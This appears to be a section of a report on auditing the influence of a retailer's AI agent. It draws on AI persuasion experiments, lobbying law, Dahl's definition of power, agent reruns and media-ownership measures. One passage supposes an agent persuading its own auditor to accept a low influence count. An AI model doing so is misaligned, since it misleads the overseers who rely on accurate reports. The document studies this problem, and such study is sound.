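A changed belief doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero.

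The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions moved mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Most of the retailer's followers presumably like the shop, so its agent might change few opinions about the warehouse and still collect many signatures. An auditor who surveyed only opinions would miss those signatures.

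In the comparison with human experts, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over a neutral chat, compared with 6.6 pence for a chat with professional canvassers.

### How long the effects last

| Experiment | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Political chats with GPT-4o, 2025 study | Full effect | 36–42 percent of it left after one month |
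| AI against human experts: opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| AI against human experts: donations | 21.3 pence | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Chatbot on college fees for immigrants | About 13 percentage points more support | About 5 points after five weeks |

The last row comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people. The 2026 experiments, by contrast, found that AI was clearly more persuasive than human experts in live chats. Newer models and a different comparison may both contribute to the difference.

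All of these figures measure persuasion after a single conversation, but an agent with followers can repeat its message every day. Nobody knows how much repetition adds to the effect. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, estimate that an experiment able to detect the accumulated effect of partisan media would need an unrealistic number of respondents.

### Why a survey effect shrinks outside the survey

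The experiments paid people for their attention. To see how many would talk to a chatbot without that arrangement, Chen and colleagues advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a campaign texted more than 1.1 million voters on behalf of an AI assistant, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is also about 0.9 percent. The report gives no measured effect on votes.

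Even people who see a message may respond to it less than survey participants do. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how large the effect of a video advertisement would be in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent of the survey effect, but answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent.

Field experiments without AI also suggest caution. Text messages raised turnout in the 2018 US midterms by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. In another experiment, researchers sent videos, texts, advertisements and postcards about election safeguards to half of a group of about 148,000 conservative voters in Texas. The campaign didn't increase trust in elections, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

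In the newest field trial of AI, *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 shopping websites to see a sales agent, a competing AI agent or no AI agent. On 20 of the sites, human chat was a fourth option. The sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent (95 percent interval 5.1 to 14.9), counting visitors who never opened the chat. Tannenbaum's company sells the agent, and the paper is an unreviewed preprint. The visitors had also already come to a shop, so the result is weak evidence of whether an agent could find its own audience or change a political opinion.

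*Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (University of Virginia, 2026) describes a planned randomised trial of AI chats on WhatsApp during this month's elections in Brazil. The trial may provide better evidence on political conversations.

### An estimate of 360 changed opinions

Suppose seeing the retailer's posts raises support for the warehouse by 3 percentage points. The estimate is then

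12,000 people reached × 0.03 = 360 changed opinions.

This works only if the 3 points refer to the share of people who support the warehouse. Many experiments instead report the average shift on a 100-point scale. An average shift of 3 could mean that everyone liked the warehouse slightly more and nobody switched sides. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that, in a study of more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives about 2.3 points for the same group and adds that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

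The result also depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumption | Calculation | Changed opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 12,000 × 3% | 360 |
| Every follower saw the posts | 50,000 × 3% | 1,500 |
| The posts work as well as the immigration chatbot did in a survey | 12,000 × 13% | 1,560 |
| The 3 points are a survey effect, and 14% of it survives in real life | 12,000 × 0.42% | About 50 |
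| Only 3,000 of the people reached live in the city | 3,000 × 3% | 90 |
| 40% of the effect is left after a month | 360 × 40% | 144 |

An auditor should publish the range and the assumptions, because 360 by itself looks far more precise than it is.

If someone has measured the change in a whole population, the auditor can work backwards to the effect on each person reached. *Blameocracy*, a study of political rhetoric and donations, uses a standard formula for this. *Blameocracy* (2025) divides the change by the share of people exposed, then by the share who weren't going to act anyway. Suppose all 12,000 people reached were followers, or 24 percent of the 50,000, and support among all followers rose by 0.72 percentage points because of the posts. If 40 percent would have supported the warehouse anyway, the persuasion rate is

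(0.0072 / 0.24) × 1 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.05.

The posts therefore persuaded 5 percent of the people who saw them and weren't already supporters. If the estimate of reach is wrong, this rate is wrong by the same factor. In *Blameocracy*, the rate is 0.94 percent if the message reached everyone it could have reached, and about 9.45 percent if it reached a tenth of them.

The auditor could measure the effect instead of assuming it is 3 points if the platform hid the posts from a random half of the people who would otherwise see them, then surveyed both halves. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference, she would need about 4,400 answers from each half, and the agent reached only 12,000 people. Detecting a 0.42-point difference would take more than 200,000 answers from each half. For an agent with an audience of this size, she will usually have to use an effect estimated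 in a larger study.

### One planning officer

Suppose the agent also exchanged 15 emails with the planning officer who advises the city council on the warehouse. She adds one person to its reach and, at 3 percentage points, 0.03 to the expected number of changed opinions, for a total of 360.03. But her advice could decide whether the retailer gets its warehouse, even if the residents' 360 changed opinions have no effect on the decision.

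Giving the officer a larger weight wouldn't solve this, because nobody knows whether she should count as a hundred residents or a hundred thousand. The auditor should list people like her separately, with the decision each one can affect, the number of exchanges and any other advice they received. The list should include anyone who oversees the agent, because an agent that persuades its auditor to accept a low count has gained influence that wouldn't appear in any audience figure.

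### Influence that no follower count shows

Private conversations don't appear on a public page. If the retailer's support sub-agent had 900 chats in March, averaging eight minutes each, customers spent 7,200 minutes with it, about seven times as long as people spent on the public posts. The retailer has the transcripts, so the auditor can sample them to see how often the sub-agent mentioned the warehouse. When an agent works through another company's messaging service, that company may be the only one with a complete record.

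An agent can also influence other agents. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether persuasive messages change how AI agents later carry out coding and web-research tasks. They did, but agents that changed their stated views more easily didn't reliably change their work more. Asking an agent for its opinion is therefore a poor way to tell whether another agent has influenced it.

Suppose the retailer's warehouse agent reads a sales forecast from the marketing sub-agent and orders 5,000 extra bicycle helmets. The forecast reached no people, so every audience measure stays at zero. To detect this kind of influence, the auditor needs a list of the agents that read the forecast and a record of what they did next. She can then run the warehouse agent in a test copy of the system, with the same data but without the forecast, and see whether it still orders the helmets.

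## Why lobbying law counts money and contacts instead of influence

The retailer's 15 emails to the planning officer were lobbying in the ordinary sense. Someone paid to send such emails may have to register as a lobbyist and report who paid for the work, how much it cost and which officials or policies it targeted. No major lobbying law requires anyone to report whether an official decided differently as a result.

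### What three lobbying laws measure

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act covers attempts to influence Congress and senior federal officials. According to the House Clerk's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a paid employee is a lobbyist if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of her working time on lobbying, including research and planning, over any three-month period. Her employer must then register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These dollar thresholds date from January 2025 and are next due to be adjusted for inflation in 2029, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025).

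A lot of lobbying falls below these thresholds. Suppose ten employees each spend 100 hours of a 520-hour quarter on lobbying. That is 19 percent of their time, so none of them counts as a lobbyist and the company doesn't have to register, despite 1,000 hours of work. A former senator who decides whether a bill passes with a single phone call doesn't count as a lobbyist either, nor does a strategist who plans a whole campaign but never contacts an official.

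Canada counts the hours that all of an organisation's employees spend lobbying. Under the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Significant part of duties registration threshold for organizations and corporations*, the organisation must register once the total reaches 8 hours in any four consecutive weeks. Preparation and appeals to the public count toward the total. A half-hour meeting attended by four employees uses two of the eight hours. The ten Americans would reach the limit on their first day. Until January 2026 the threshold was 32 hours a month, according to the Commissioner's announcement of the change.

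The EU's Transparency Register has no minimum for money or time. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) covers any activity meant to influence EU policy or decisions, including publicity campaigns and opinion polls, but has a long list of exceptions. Registration is formally voluntary, but organisations need it for certain activities, such as meeting a European Commissioner, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*. Members of the European Parliament can still meet unregistered lobbyists, which Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* calls a severe loophole.

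| Law | What it measures | Examples of what stays unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Spending or income, number of contacts, share of each person's time | A single contact; unpaid work; many employees who each stay under 20 percent |
| Canada (in-house lobbying) | Total hours of all employees | Less than 8 hours in four weeks; talks about the award of a government contract |
| EU | Purpose of the activity; registrants then report costs and staff | Unplanned meetings; answers to an official's specific request; individuals acting only for themselves |

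None of these laws would cover the emails to the planning officer, because she works for a city.

The reported figures are rough even as measures of activity. EU registrants that lobby for their own interests estimate their annual costs in brackets, the highest being €10 million or more. Meta declares that bracket, according to *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026) by the campaign group LobbyControl. It would still declare the same bracket if it spent five times as much. LobbyControl totals the declarations of 173 companies and associations at €381.75 million a year, which looks more precise than such brackets allow.

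Counts of contacts also depend on who has to report them. The Good Lobby's *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting* found that members of the new European Parliament had disclosed more than 30,000 lobbying meetings, 314 percent more than in the same period of the previous term. But only members in certain leading roles used to have to disclose meetings, and now all members and their assistants do. The number of meetings may therefore have risen much less than the number of disclosures, or not at all.

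Enforcement is slow too. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that prosecutors in Washington received 3,566 referrals for missing quarterly reports from 2015 to 2024. About 63 percent were still pending in December 2024.

### Influence as a difference nobody observes

Definitions of influence usually start from Dahl's 1957 article *The Concept of Power*. In it, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do" (quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*). In one of Dahl's examples, a man on a street corner commands all cars to drive on the right. The drivers do, but he has no power over them because they would have driven on the right anyway.

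Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something if A tries to bring it about, and p₂ the probability if A doesn't try. Then

A's power over B in this matter = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose the planning officer has a 70 percent chance of recommending the warehouse after the agent's emails, and would have had a 60 percent chance without them. The agent's influence on her is 0.10. But she makes only one recommendation. If she recommends the warehouse, the auditor sees a "yes" and cannot observe what she would have done without the emails. A law requiring the retailer to report the agent's influence would require a number the retailer doesn't know.

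Comparing many decisions can help, but lobbyists don't choose their targets at random. They often spend their time on officials who already agree with them, partly because those officials can use the help. They also prefer fights they expect to win. Suppose one lobbyist takes ten cases that each have an 80 percent chance of success whatever he does. Another takes ten cases and raises the chance of success in each from 10 to 30 percent. On average, the first wins eight and the second wins three. The first has the better record even though he had no influence and the second added two wins.

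Opposing lobbying efforts can also cancel out, which hides the influence of both. If the retailer's campaign raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points and a residents' group lowers it by 20, the chance is the same as if neither had lobbied. A researcher who compares heavily lobbied decisions with those that drew little lobbying would find no difference, even though either side would probably have done worse if it hadn't lobbied.

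Some of the most effective lobbying may prevent a proposal from being made. If the retailer persuades an official to drop a plan for a warehouse tax before anyone else hears of it, there is no vote to study. Critics of Dahl's work have emphasized this kind of agenda control. The political scientist David Baldwin replies that their criticism applies to one measure Dahl used in a later study, success in starting or vetoing proposals, and not to the 1957 definition. Baldwin seems right, because keeping a plan off the agenda changes what would otherwise have happened and so counts as influence under that definition. However, a researcher who counts only proposals will miss it.

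Officials may also act on wishes that nobody has expressed. A mayor might never propose a tax because she expects the city's largest employer to object. The employer's lobbying records would be accurate but empty, even though it had influenced her. An observer can also see influence where there is none. Dahl noticed that a "chameleon" senator, who guesses how the majority will vote and then takes that position, would look very influential.

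### What researchers have measured instead

Andreas Dür's *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) divides methods of measuring influence into three groups. Researchers can follow a single decision step by step, but this is hard to do for many decisions. They can ask participants who was influential, which measures reputation. They can also compare the outcome with what each group wanted, which works at scale but can make a group look influential when it merely agreed with the outcome. Dür recommends combining the methods.

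The largest study of ordinary Washington lobbying is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. They chose 98 issues by asking lobbyists what they were working on, so that the sample wouldn't include only famous disputes, and followed each issue for up to four years. Policy didn't change at all on roughly 60 percent of the issues. A side's resources were only weakly related to whether it won.

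This is good evidence that money doesn't simply buy new policy, but much weaker evidence that money has no influence. The researchers point out that existing policy reflects the balance of power in earlier fights, so a wealthy group may only need to keep things as they are. The sample also leaves out anything nobody was lobbying on, including plans officials had already abandoned.

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared outcomes with preferences on a larger scale, using 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002, as The Journalist's Resource summarises. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the policy was adopted within four years. In a model with all three groups, going from the lowest to the highest support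 among the affluent raised the estimated chance of adoption by 76 percentage points, compared with 56 for interest groups and 3 for people with middle incomes.

Several replies dispute how much this shows. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) notes that the model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, and argues that it could easily understate the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53 percent of the time.

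Even an undisputed result would show only whose wishes match policy, not who caused the policy. *Power and Luck*, by Lukes and Haglund, examines the view that some people we call powerful are only lucky, because they get what they want without trying. On the 90 percent of questions where both groups agreed, the data can't show whether either group had power or was just lucky that the other wanted the same thing.

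Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) has the advantage of a baseline. For 56 European Commission proposals, she compared the Commission's early position, interest groups' submissions and the final proposal. A computer program placed each text on a scale based on how often particular words appeared in it. Suppose the early position is at 0.2, a group's submission at 0.8 and the final proposal at 0.5. The distance between the group and the Commission has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, so the group counts as successful.

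The movement is informative, but something else may have caused it, such as pressure from a national government. A group that wants 0.5 could submit a text at 0.8 and appear to have won only half of what it asked for. By the time the Commission publishes an early position, lobbyists may already have influenced it.

Klüver found that lobbying success depended on the combined strength of the groups on the same side rather than on the features of a single group. This is a problem for any attempt to give each lobbyist or agent an individual influence score.

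### What a connection is worth to clients

The clearest causal result comes from *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, a 2012 working paper by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen. It studies lobbyists who had worked for a member of Congress. When the former boss leaves office, the lobbyist keeps her skills and experience but loses a contact in power. The paper compares her revenue before and after the departure with that of lobbyists whose former bosses, in the same party and chamber, stayed in office.

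A senator's departure reduced the lobbyist's revenue by 24 percent. Revenue had not been declining beforehand, and it was still about 20 percent lower three years later. At the median revenue of $760,000 a year, the drop is about $182,000. The study credits the full value of a shared contract to each person who worked on it, so this figure isn't the lobbyist's own loss of pay.

The loss was larger if the senator had served on a powerful committee, at 36 percent for the Finance Committee and 31 percent for Appropriations. The researchers found no significant change for senators on neither committee. The sample is modest, with 88 lobbyists affected by Senate departures. House departures had a smaller average effect, which could have been due to chance.

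These numbers measure what clients will pay for a connection. Clients presumably expect something in return, but they could be wrong, or they could be paying for news and introductions that don't change any decisions. The researchers say they have no direct evidence of what clients get back.

David Lowery's *Lobbying Influence* (2013) discusses why research so often fails to find strong effects when so many organisations pay for lobbying. Lowery's explanation is partly that influence is hard to define and measure, so a study may find none because its method couldn't detect it. A regulator should apply the same caution to an agent, because a finding of "no measurable influence" could mean that the agent had none or that the auditor had too little evidence to detect it, such as 15 emails and one decision.

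### Disclosing what an agent does

In a later project on unregistered lobbying, Draca says that transparency rules such as the Lobbying Disclosure Act were crucial to the revenue study because they made it possible to track individual lobbyists. Records of activity can therefore be worth collecting even if nobody can yet calculate influence from them.

The existing thresholds would work badly for agents because they measure human effort. If each email costs a retailer one cent in computing and it has no other lobbying expenses, its agent could send 1.6 million emails a quarter before reaching the American limit of $16,000. The Canadian limit counts employees' hours. If an employee spends 30 seconds approving each email, the retailer reaches the limit of 8 hours after 960 emails. If nobody approves them, it may never reach the limit. The American definition of a lobbyist also requires a paid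 "individual", which an agent probably isn't.

A disclosure rule for agents should therefore have no minimum based on cost or time. The deployer would report each official its agents contacted, the official's current post, the date, the subject and what the agent asked for. The deployer should combine the contacts of all its agents, as Canada combines the hours of all employees. The rule would need an exception for routine requests, such as asking about the status of an application. American law exempts these requests if they don't include an attempt to influence the official.

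The auditor should also update the records when an official changes posts. If the planning officer moves to the parks department, the agent's correspondence with her loses most of its value for the warehouse, even though the agent's files haven't changed.

### Running an agent with and without a message

An agent's complete logs would solve the problem of hidden contacts. They can also contain things lobbyists rarely write down, such as which officials the agent considered but decided not to approach. They may include plans the agent drafted and dropped, though the auditor should treat these only as leads.

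If the recipient of a message is an agent, the auditor can also estimate both of Dahl's probabilities. For the warehouse agent's helmet order, a single test run without the marketing sub-agent's forecast would reveal little about the forecast's influence. A language model may act differently on identical inputs, so the auditor should run the test copy many times.

Suppose the warehouse agent had also received a warning from a supplier's agent that the helmets might be recalled. The auditor runs each of the four combinations 200 times.

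| Messages the warehouse agent reads | Runs in which it orders the helmets |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60 (30%) |
| Forecast only | 140 (70%) |
| Warning only | 20 (10%) |
| Both | 60 (30%) |

The agent orders as often with both messages as with neither because their effects cancelled out. The other two rows show this, but a simple comparison of both messages with neither would miss it. The forecast raised the chance of an order by 40 percentage points (give or take about 9) without the warning, and by 20 points (give or take about 8) with it. The marketing sub-agent's influence therefore depends on what else the recipient had read, which the auditor has to specify. The warehouse agent had read the warning, so the relevant figure here is 20 points.

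These runs don't remove every obstacle. The warehouse agent's notes might contain the line "marketing likes full shelves". The agent would then order extra helmets with or without the forecast, much as the mayor never suggests the tax, so deleting the message would show no effect. The auditor could delete the note too, but only if she knew it mattered. In a long exchange, removing one message also changes every later reply, and if some of those replies came from people, she can't know what they would have written instead. She also needs the same version of the model, which its provider may have withdrawn.

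None of this works for the planning officer, because the auditor can rerun the agent that wrote to her but not the officer herself. The auditor could have a language model play the officer, but that would show how the model responds to the emails, and nobody has checked whether a real officer would respond the same way.

If an agent lobbies many officials on similar decisions, the deployer could randomly choose which ones the agent contacts, so that it doesn't write only to likely supporters. If about half of the officials would agree anyway, the auditor would need about 390 officials who were contacted and 390 who weren't to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. That might be possible for an agent that writes to town councils across a country. The retailer wants only one warehouse in one city, so the auditor should record the agent's influence as "unknown"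 in the planning officer's entry on the separate list of decision-makers.

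## How media-concentration law tried to measure power over opinion

Lobbying laws do not measure influence, but regulators of media ownership have tried to calculate it. They need to decide when one owner has too many newspapers, stations and websites for a healthy public debate. A regulator of AI agents faces a similar question when one deployer runs a newsletter, a social account and thousands of private chats.

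### The FCC's Diversity Index

In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, decided to replace its ban on owning a newspaper and a television station in the same community with limits that depended on the size of the local market. It invented the Diversity Index to set these limits, which it said would "withstand future judicial scrutiny".

The index adapts the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add the squares, so that large shares count for more. Ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and five score 5 × 20² = 2,000.

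The FCC calculated its version as follows:

1. It weighted each medium using a survey of where people get local news. Broadcast television got 33.8 percent, radio 24.9, daily newspapers 20.2, weekly newspapers 8.6 and the Internet 12.5.
2. It divided each medium's weight equally among the outlets in the market.
3. It added up each owner's shares across all media.
4. It squared each owner's total and added the squares.

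In symbols,

Diversity Index = the sum over all owners of (the sum over all media of w × n / N)²,

where w is the medium's weight, n is the number of its outlets that the owner has, and N is the number in the market.

The appendices to the order, in the FCC's *List of Commenters*, work this out for ten markets. One of the smallest is Charlottesville, Virginia.

| Owner | Outlets | Weighted share | Squared |
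|---|---|---|---|
| Public television | 2 of 3 television stations | 22.5 | 507.8 |
| Waterman Broadcasting | 1 of 3 television stations | 11.3 | 126.9 |
| Daily Progress | The only daily newspaper | 20.2 | 409.9 |
| Clear Channel | 6 of 17 radio stations | 8.8 | 77.2 |
| Eure Communications | 4 of 17 radio stations | 5.9 | 34.3 |
| Six other radio owners | 7 of 17 radio stations | 1.5 to 2.9 each | 19.3 |
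| Weekly newspapers | Treated as one owner | 8.6 | 73.2 |
| Internet by cable | Treated as one owner | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Other Internet connections | Treated as one owner | 10.2 | 104.3 |
| **Diversity Index** | | | **1,358** |

If Waterman bought the Daily Progress, their combined share would be 31.5. The square of that share is 993, while the squares of the separate shares add up to 537, so the index would rise by 456 to 1,814. The FCC prohibited such mergers in markets with three or fewer television stations.

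Public television scores higher than the town's only daily newspaper because it has two of the three stations, regardless of how many people watch them. If shares were based on viewing time and Waterman's station had 90 percent of it, the station's weighted share would be 30.4 instead of 11.3, and buying the newspaper would raise the index by 1,232 instead of 456.

### Why the court rejected it

In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court told the FCC to justify its limits or change them. The court did not object in principle to starting from the competition formula, but it found three faults in how the FCC had used it.

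One fault was dividing each medium's share equally among its outlets. New York had 23 television stations, so a station run by Dutchess Community College received 1.5 percent (33.8 / 23). The New York Times Company received 1.0 percent for one of 21 daily newspapers and 0.4 percent for one of 60 radio stations, or 1.4 percent in total. The court said that accepting this result would require it "to abandon both logic and reality".

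The FCC replied that stations can change their programmes, so present audiences don't predict future ones. It also worried that deciding which programmes count as news would raise constitutional problems. The court pointed out that the FCC had already used audience behaviour to weight the media by asking people where they got their local news, and that it could have asked about individual outlets too.

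The FCC had also counted the Internet but left out cable television, because it doubted that cable offered much independent local news. The court found that the same doubt applied to the Internet, because most local news sites belonged to newspapers and television stations that the index had already counted.

The limits were also inconsistent with the scores. In markets with five television stations, the FCC allowed one owner to combine a newspaper, a television station and half the permitted number of radio stations, which raised the index by an average of 393. It prohibited combining a newspaper with two television stations, which raised it by 376. The court let the FCC choose where to set the limits, but required it to explain why it would permit a larger increase while prohibiting a smaller one.

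Outsiders might have caught some of these errors if they had seen the index in time. FCC Commissioner Jonathan Adelstein complained in his dissent that the "peculiar diversity index" would become public only after the vote. The court advised the FCC to invite comments on any new measure before adopting it.

In December 2007 the FCC turned to a simpler rule, under which it presumed that certain newspaper and broadcasting combinations in the 20 largest markets were in the public interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC Media Ownership Rules*. The FCC later repealed the restriction on such combinations, and the Supreme Court upheld the repeal in 2021.

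### Converting newspapers into television viewers in Germany

German law presumes that a broadcaster has dominant power over opinion if its channels account for 30 percent of national viewing. The threshold drops to 25 percent if the company also dominates a related media market, or if its overall influence equals that of a 30 percent audience share. The responsible commission, the KEK, nevertheless found dominant power in a company below 25 percent (Langenfeld 2006).

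Axel Springer, the publisher of the newspaper *Bild*, wanted to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1, whose channels had 22.06 percent of viewing. The KEK treated the statutory thresholds as a model rather than a minimum, and converted Springer's other media into television shares. *Media Law Reservations about Springer/ProSiebenSat.1 Merger* (Scheuer, 2006) reports that the KEK judged how closely each medium resembled television in suggestive power, breadth of impact and topicality.

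The table uses figures from TNS Infratest's *Beurteilung der Rechenmethode der KEK zur Bestimmung von Meinungsmacht* (2006), which Bavaria's media regulator commissioned as a review of the KEK's method.

| Market | Share after the merger | Weight | Television equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 22.06% | 1 | 22.1 |
| Daily newspapers | 26% | 2/3 | 17.3 |
| Online | 5.7% | 1/2 | 2.8 |
| Magazines | 8.16% | 1/10 | 0.8 |
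| Programme guides and radio | Not itemised here | 1/7 and 1/2 | About 4 (the remainder) |
| **Total** | | | **47** |

The KEK then subtracted a 5-point bonus for airtime set aside for regional programmes and independent producers, which left 42 percent. Scheuer gives 42 percent as the total and discusses the bonus separately. If the bonus still had to be subtracted, the result would be 37 percent, still above 30 percent.

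TNS Infratest found no calculation behind any of the weights. For example, the KEK argued plausibly that radio influences opinion less than television, but did not explain why its weight should be a half rather than a third. Some choices of market were just as debatable. The KEK separated programme guides from other magazines and gave them a higher weight, so one copy of a television guide counted for more than one copy of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. TNS Infratest says it counted ten times as much, although its own circulation figures imply about eight times.

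The online figure was partly a guess. The two companies had 11.3 percent of measured page views, and the KEK halved that share because the measurement covered "perhaps" half of all traffic. If the measurement covered only a quarter, the share would be 2.8 percent.

TNS Infratest also objected that the KEK's method can produce totals above 100 percent, since a company that owned everything would score about 291. This objection seems weaker, because the KEK was calculating an equivalent rather than a share of one market. Dividing by 2.91 would reduce the merged company's score from 47 to 16, but it would also reduce the 30 percent threshold to about 10, so the company would still exceed it.

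The outcome also didn't depend on the exact newspaper weight. If the KEK had halved the weight from two-thirds to one-third, the result would have been about 33 percent instead of 42. Only a weight of about one-fifth would have brought it down to 30 percent. The KEK could have published this range of weights to show that it didn't need to defend exactly two-thirds.

Springer abandoned the takeover, which the Bundeskartellamt (2006), Germany's competition authority, had separately prohibited because of its effects on advertising and newspaper markets. But Springer kept challenging the media-law decision. IRIS, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that a Bavarian court found that the KEK had "overstepped" its role, and that in 2014 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the takeover had been acceptable under media law.

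The ruling made the weights largely irrelevant. Mainz Media Forum's *Vielfaltsicherung am Ende* (2014) explains that the KEK can now usually examine a company's other media only if the company has at least 20 percent of viewing after the bonus is subtracted. ProSiebenSat.1 would have fallen short, with 22.06 − 5 = 17.06 percent. According to the KEK's *Jahresbericht*, no large German television company has reached the threshold since the ruling, and Amazon or Netflix could merge with ProSiebenSat.1 without any review by the KEK. A threshold based on television is easy to apply, but it misses companies whose power lies outside television.

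### Ofcom's share of references

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, avoids setting a separate weight for each medium. It surveys people about which news sources they use and how often, and counts each use as a reference. A provider's share of references is

its references, weighted by frequency / all references, weighted by frequency.

Suppose Ann watches Channel A seven days a week and reads the local newspaper on three. Ben reads the newspaper on five days and an agent's newsletter on five. Together they make 20 references a week: 8 to the newspaper (40 percent), 7 to Channel A (35 percent) and 5 to the newsletter (25 percent).

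Ofcom can assign references either to the brand people see or to the company that produces the news. ITN, for instance, produces news for several British channels. An auditor of agents would need both counts, because one deployer could publish ten newsletters under different names.

The measure counts a glance at a headline the same as an hour-long programme. It also gives more weight to people who use more sources. Someone who uses ten sources a day adds 70 references a week, while someone who uses one adds 7, even though the second person is probably easier to mislead.

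Ofcom used the measure in 2010 when it reviewed News Corporation's bid for full ownership of the broadcaster BSkyB. It still uses the measure alongside other evidence, such as audience size and how owners control the news. In 2012 it advised the government against an absolute limit on any company's share of the news market. The measure has probably lasted partly because no merger's legality depends on that percentage alone.

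### Prat's worst case

In *Media Power* (2018), the economist Andrea Prat asks how large an election victory a media owner could overturn if voters were as easy to mislead as possible. He starts with the owner's attention share, which is the average fraction of a voter's attention that goes to the owner's sources. The simplest version of the measure divides each voter's attention equally among the sources she follows.

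Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 10 get all their news from one owner, 40 follow that owner and three others, and 50 follow four other sources. The owner reaches half the voters, but its attention share is

(10 × 1 + 40 × 1/4) / 100 = 20 percent.

If everyone used each source daily, the owner's share of references would be 50 / 370, or 13.5 percent. Attention share is higher because it gives full weight to the ten voters who have no other source.

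In the worst case, each voter remembers one news item from a source she follows and believes it without suspecting bias. The owner then controls the votes of 20 percent of the electorate and directs them all to its preferred candidate. The opponent can get votes only from the other 80 percent. If she would have won 62.5 percent in a fair election, she now gets 0.8 × 62.5 = 50 percent, which is a tie. The owner has wiped out a lead of 25 points, from 62.5 against 37.5. In general,

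power index = a / (1 − a),

where a is the attention share. Here it is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. At an attention share of 50 percent the index reaches 1, meaning that the owner could overturn even a unanimous result.

The index puts an upper limit on an owner's influence, so calculating it doesn't require knowing how people would have voted without that influence. This is similar to counting what an agent could do with its access, whether or not it has done it. But the index doesn't distinguish owners that mislead their audiences from those that don't, so a trusted public broadcaster with a large audience will rank near the top however fair its reporting is.

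Suppose the retailer's agent reaches 3,000 of the city's 200,000 voters, and each of them also follows four other sources. The agent's attention share is (3,000 × 1/5) / 200,000 = 0.3 percent, equivalent to the full attention of 600 voters. Its power index is also about 0.3 percent. The earlier estimate of 90 changed opinions among city residents is well below this upper limit. The index measures power over elections, so it doesn't apply to the planning officer's decision.

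Researchers have used Prat's approach to compare media companies, but no major media-ownership law appears to use it to set a limit. A regulator would need survey data on all the sources each person uses, which a platform's audience figures don't provide.

### European and American rules since then

Since August 2025, Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act has required each EU country to assess media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence, but it doesn't prescribe a formula. The assessment must consider the merger's effect on public opinion and the variety of media, taking account of the online environment and the companies' other interests. It must also consider safeguards for editorial independence and whether the companies could survive without the merger.

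Article 22 also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on these factors. Guidelines can make assessments more consistent, but they don't turn the factors into a numerical cap. Article 24 may be more directly useful to an auditor of agents because it requires audience-measurement systems, including those that companies run themselves, to be transparent, comparable and verifiable.

A United States statute still caps the share of the country's television households that one company's stations may reach. Congress set the cap at 39 percent in 2004. It counts all households in the stations' areas, even those that never watch. Stations on UHF frequencies count for half because their signals used to be weaker, so a company whose UHF stations cover 70 percent of households is counted as reaching 35 percent. The FCC abolished this discount in 2016, restored it in 2017 and then opened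 a review of the whole cap. In June 2025 it asked for new comments, including on whether it can change the cap without Congress.

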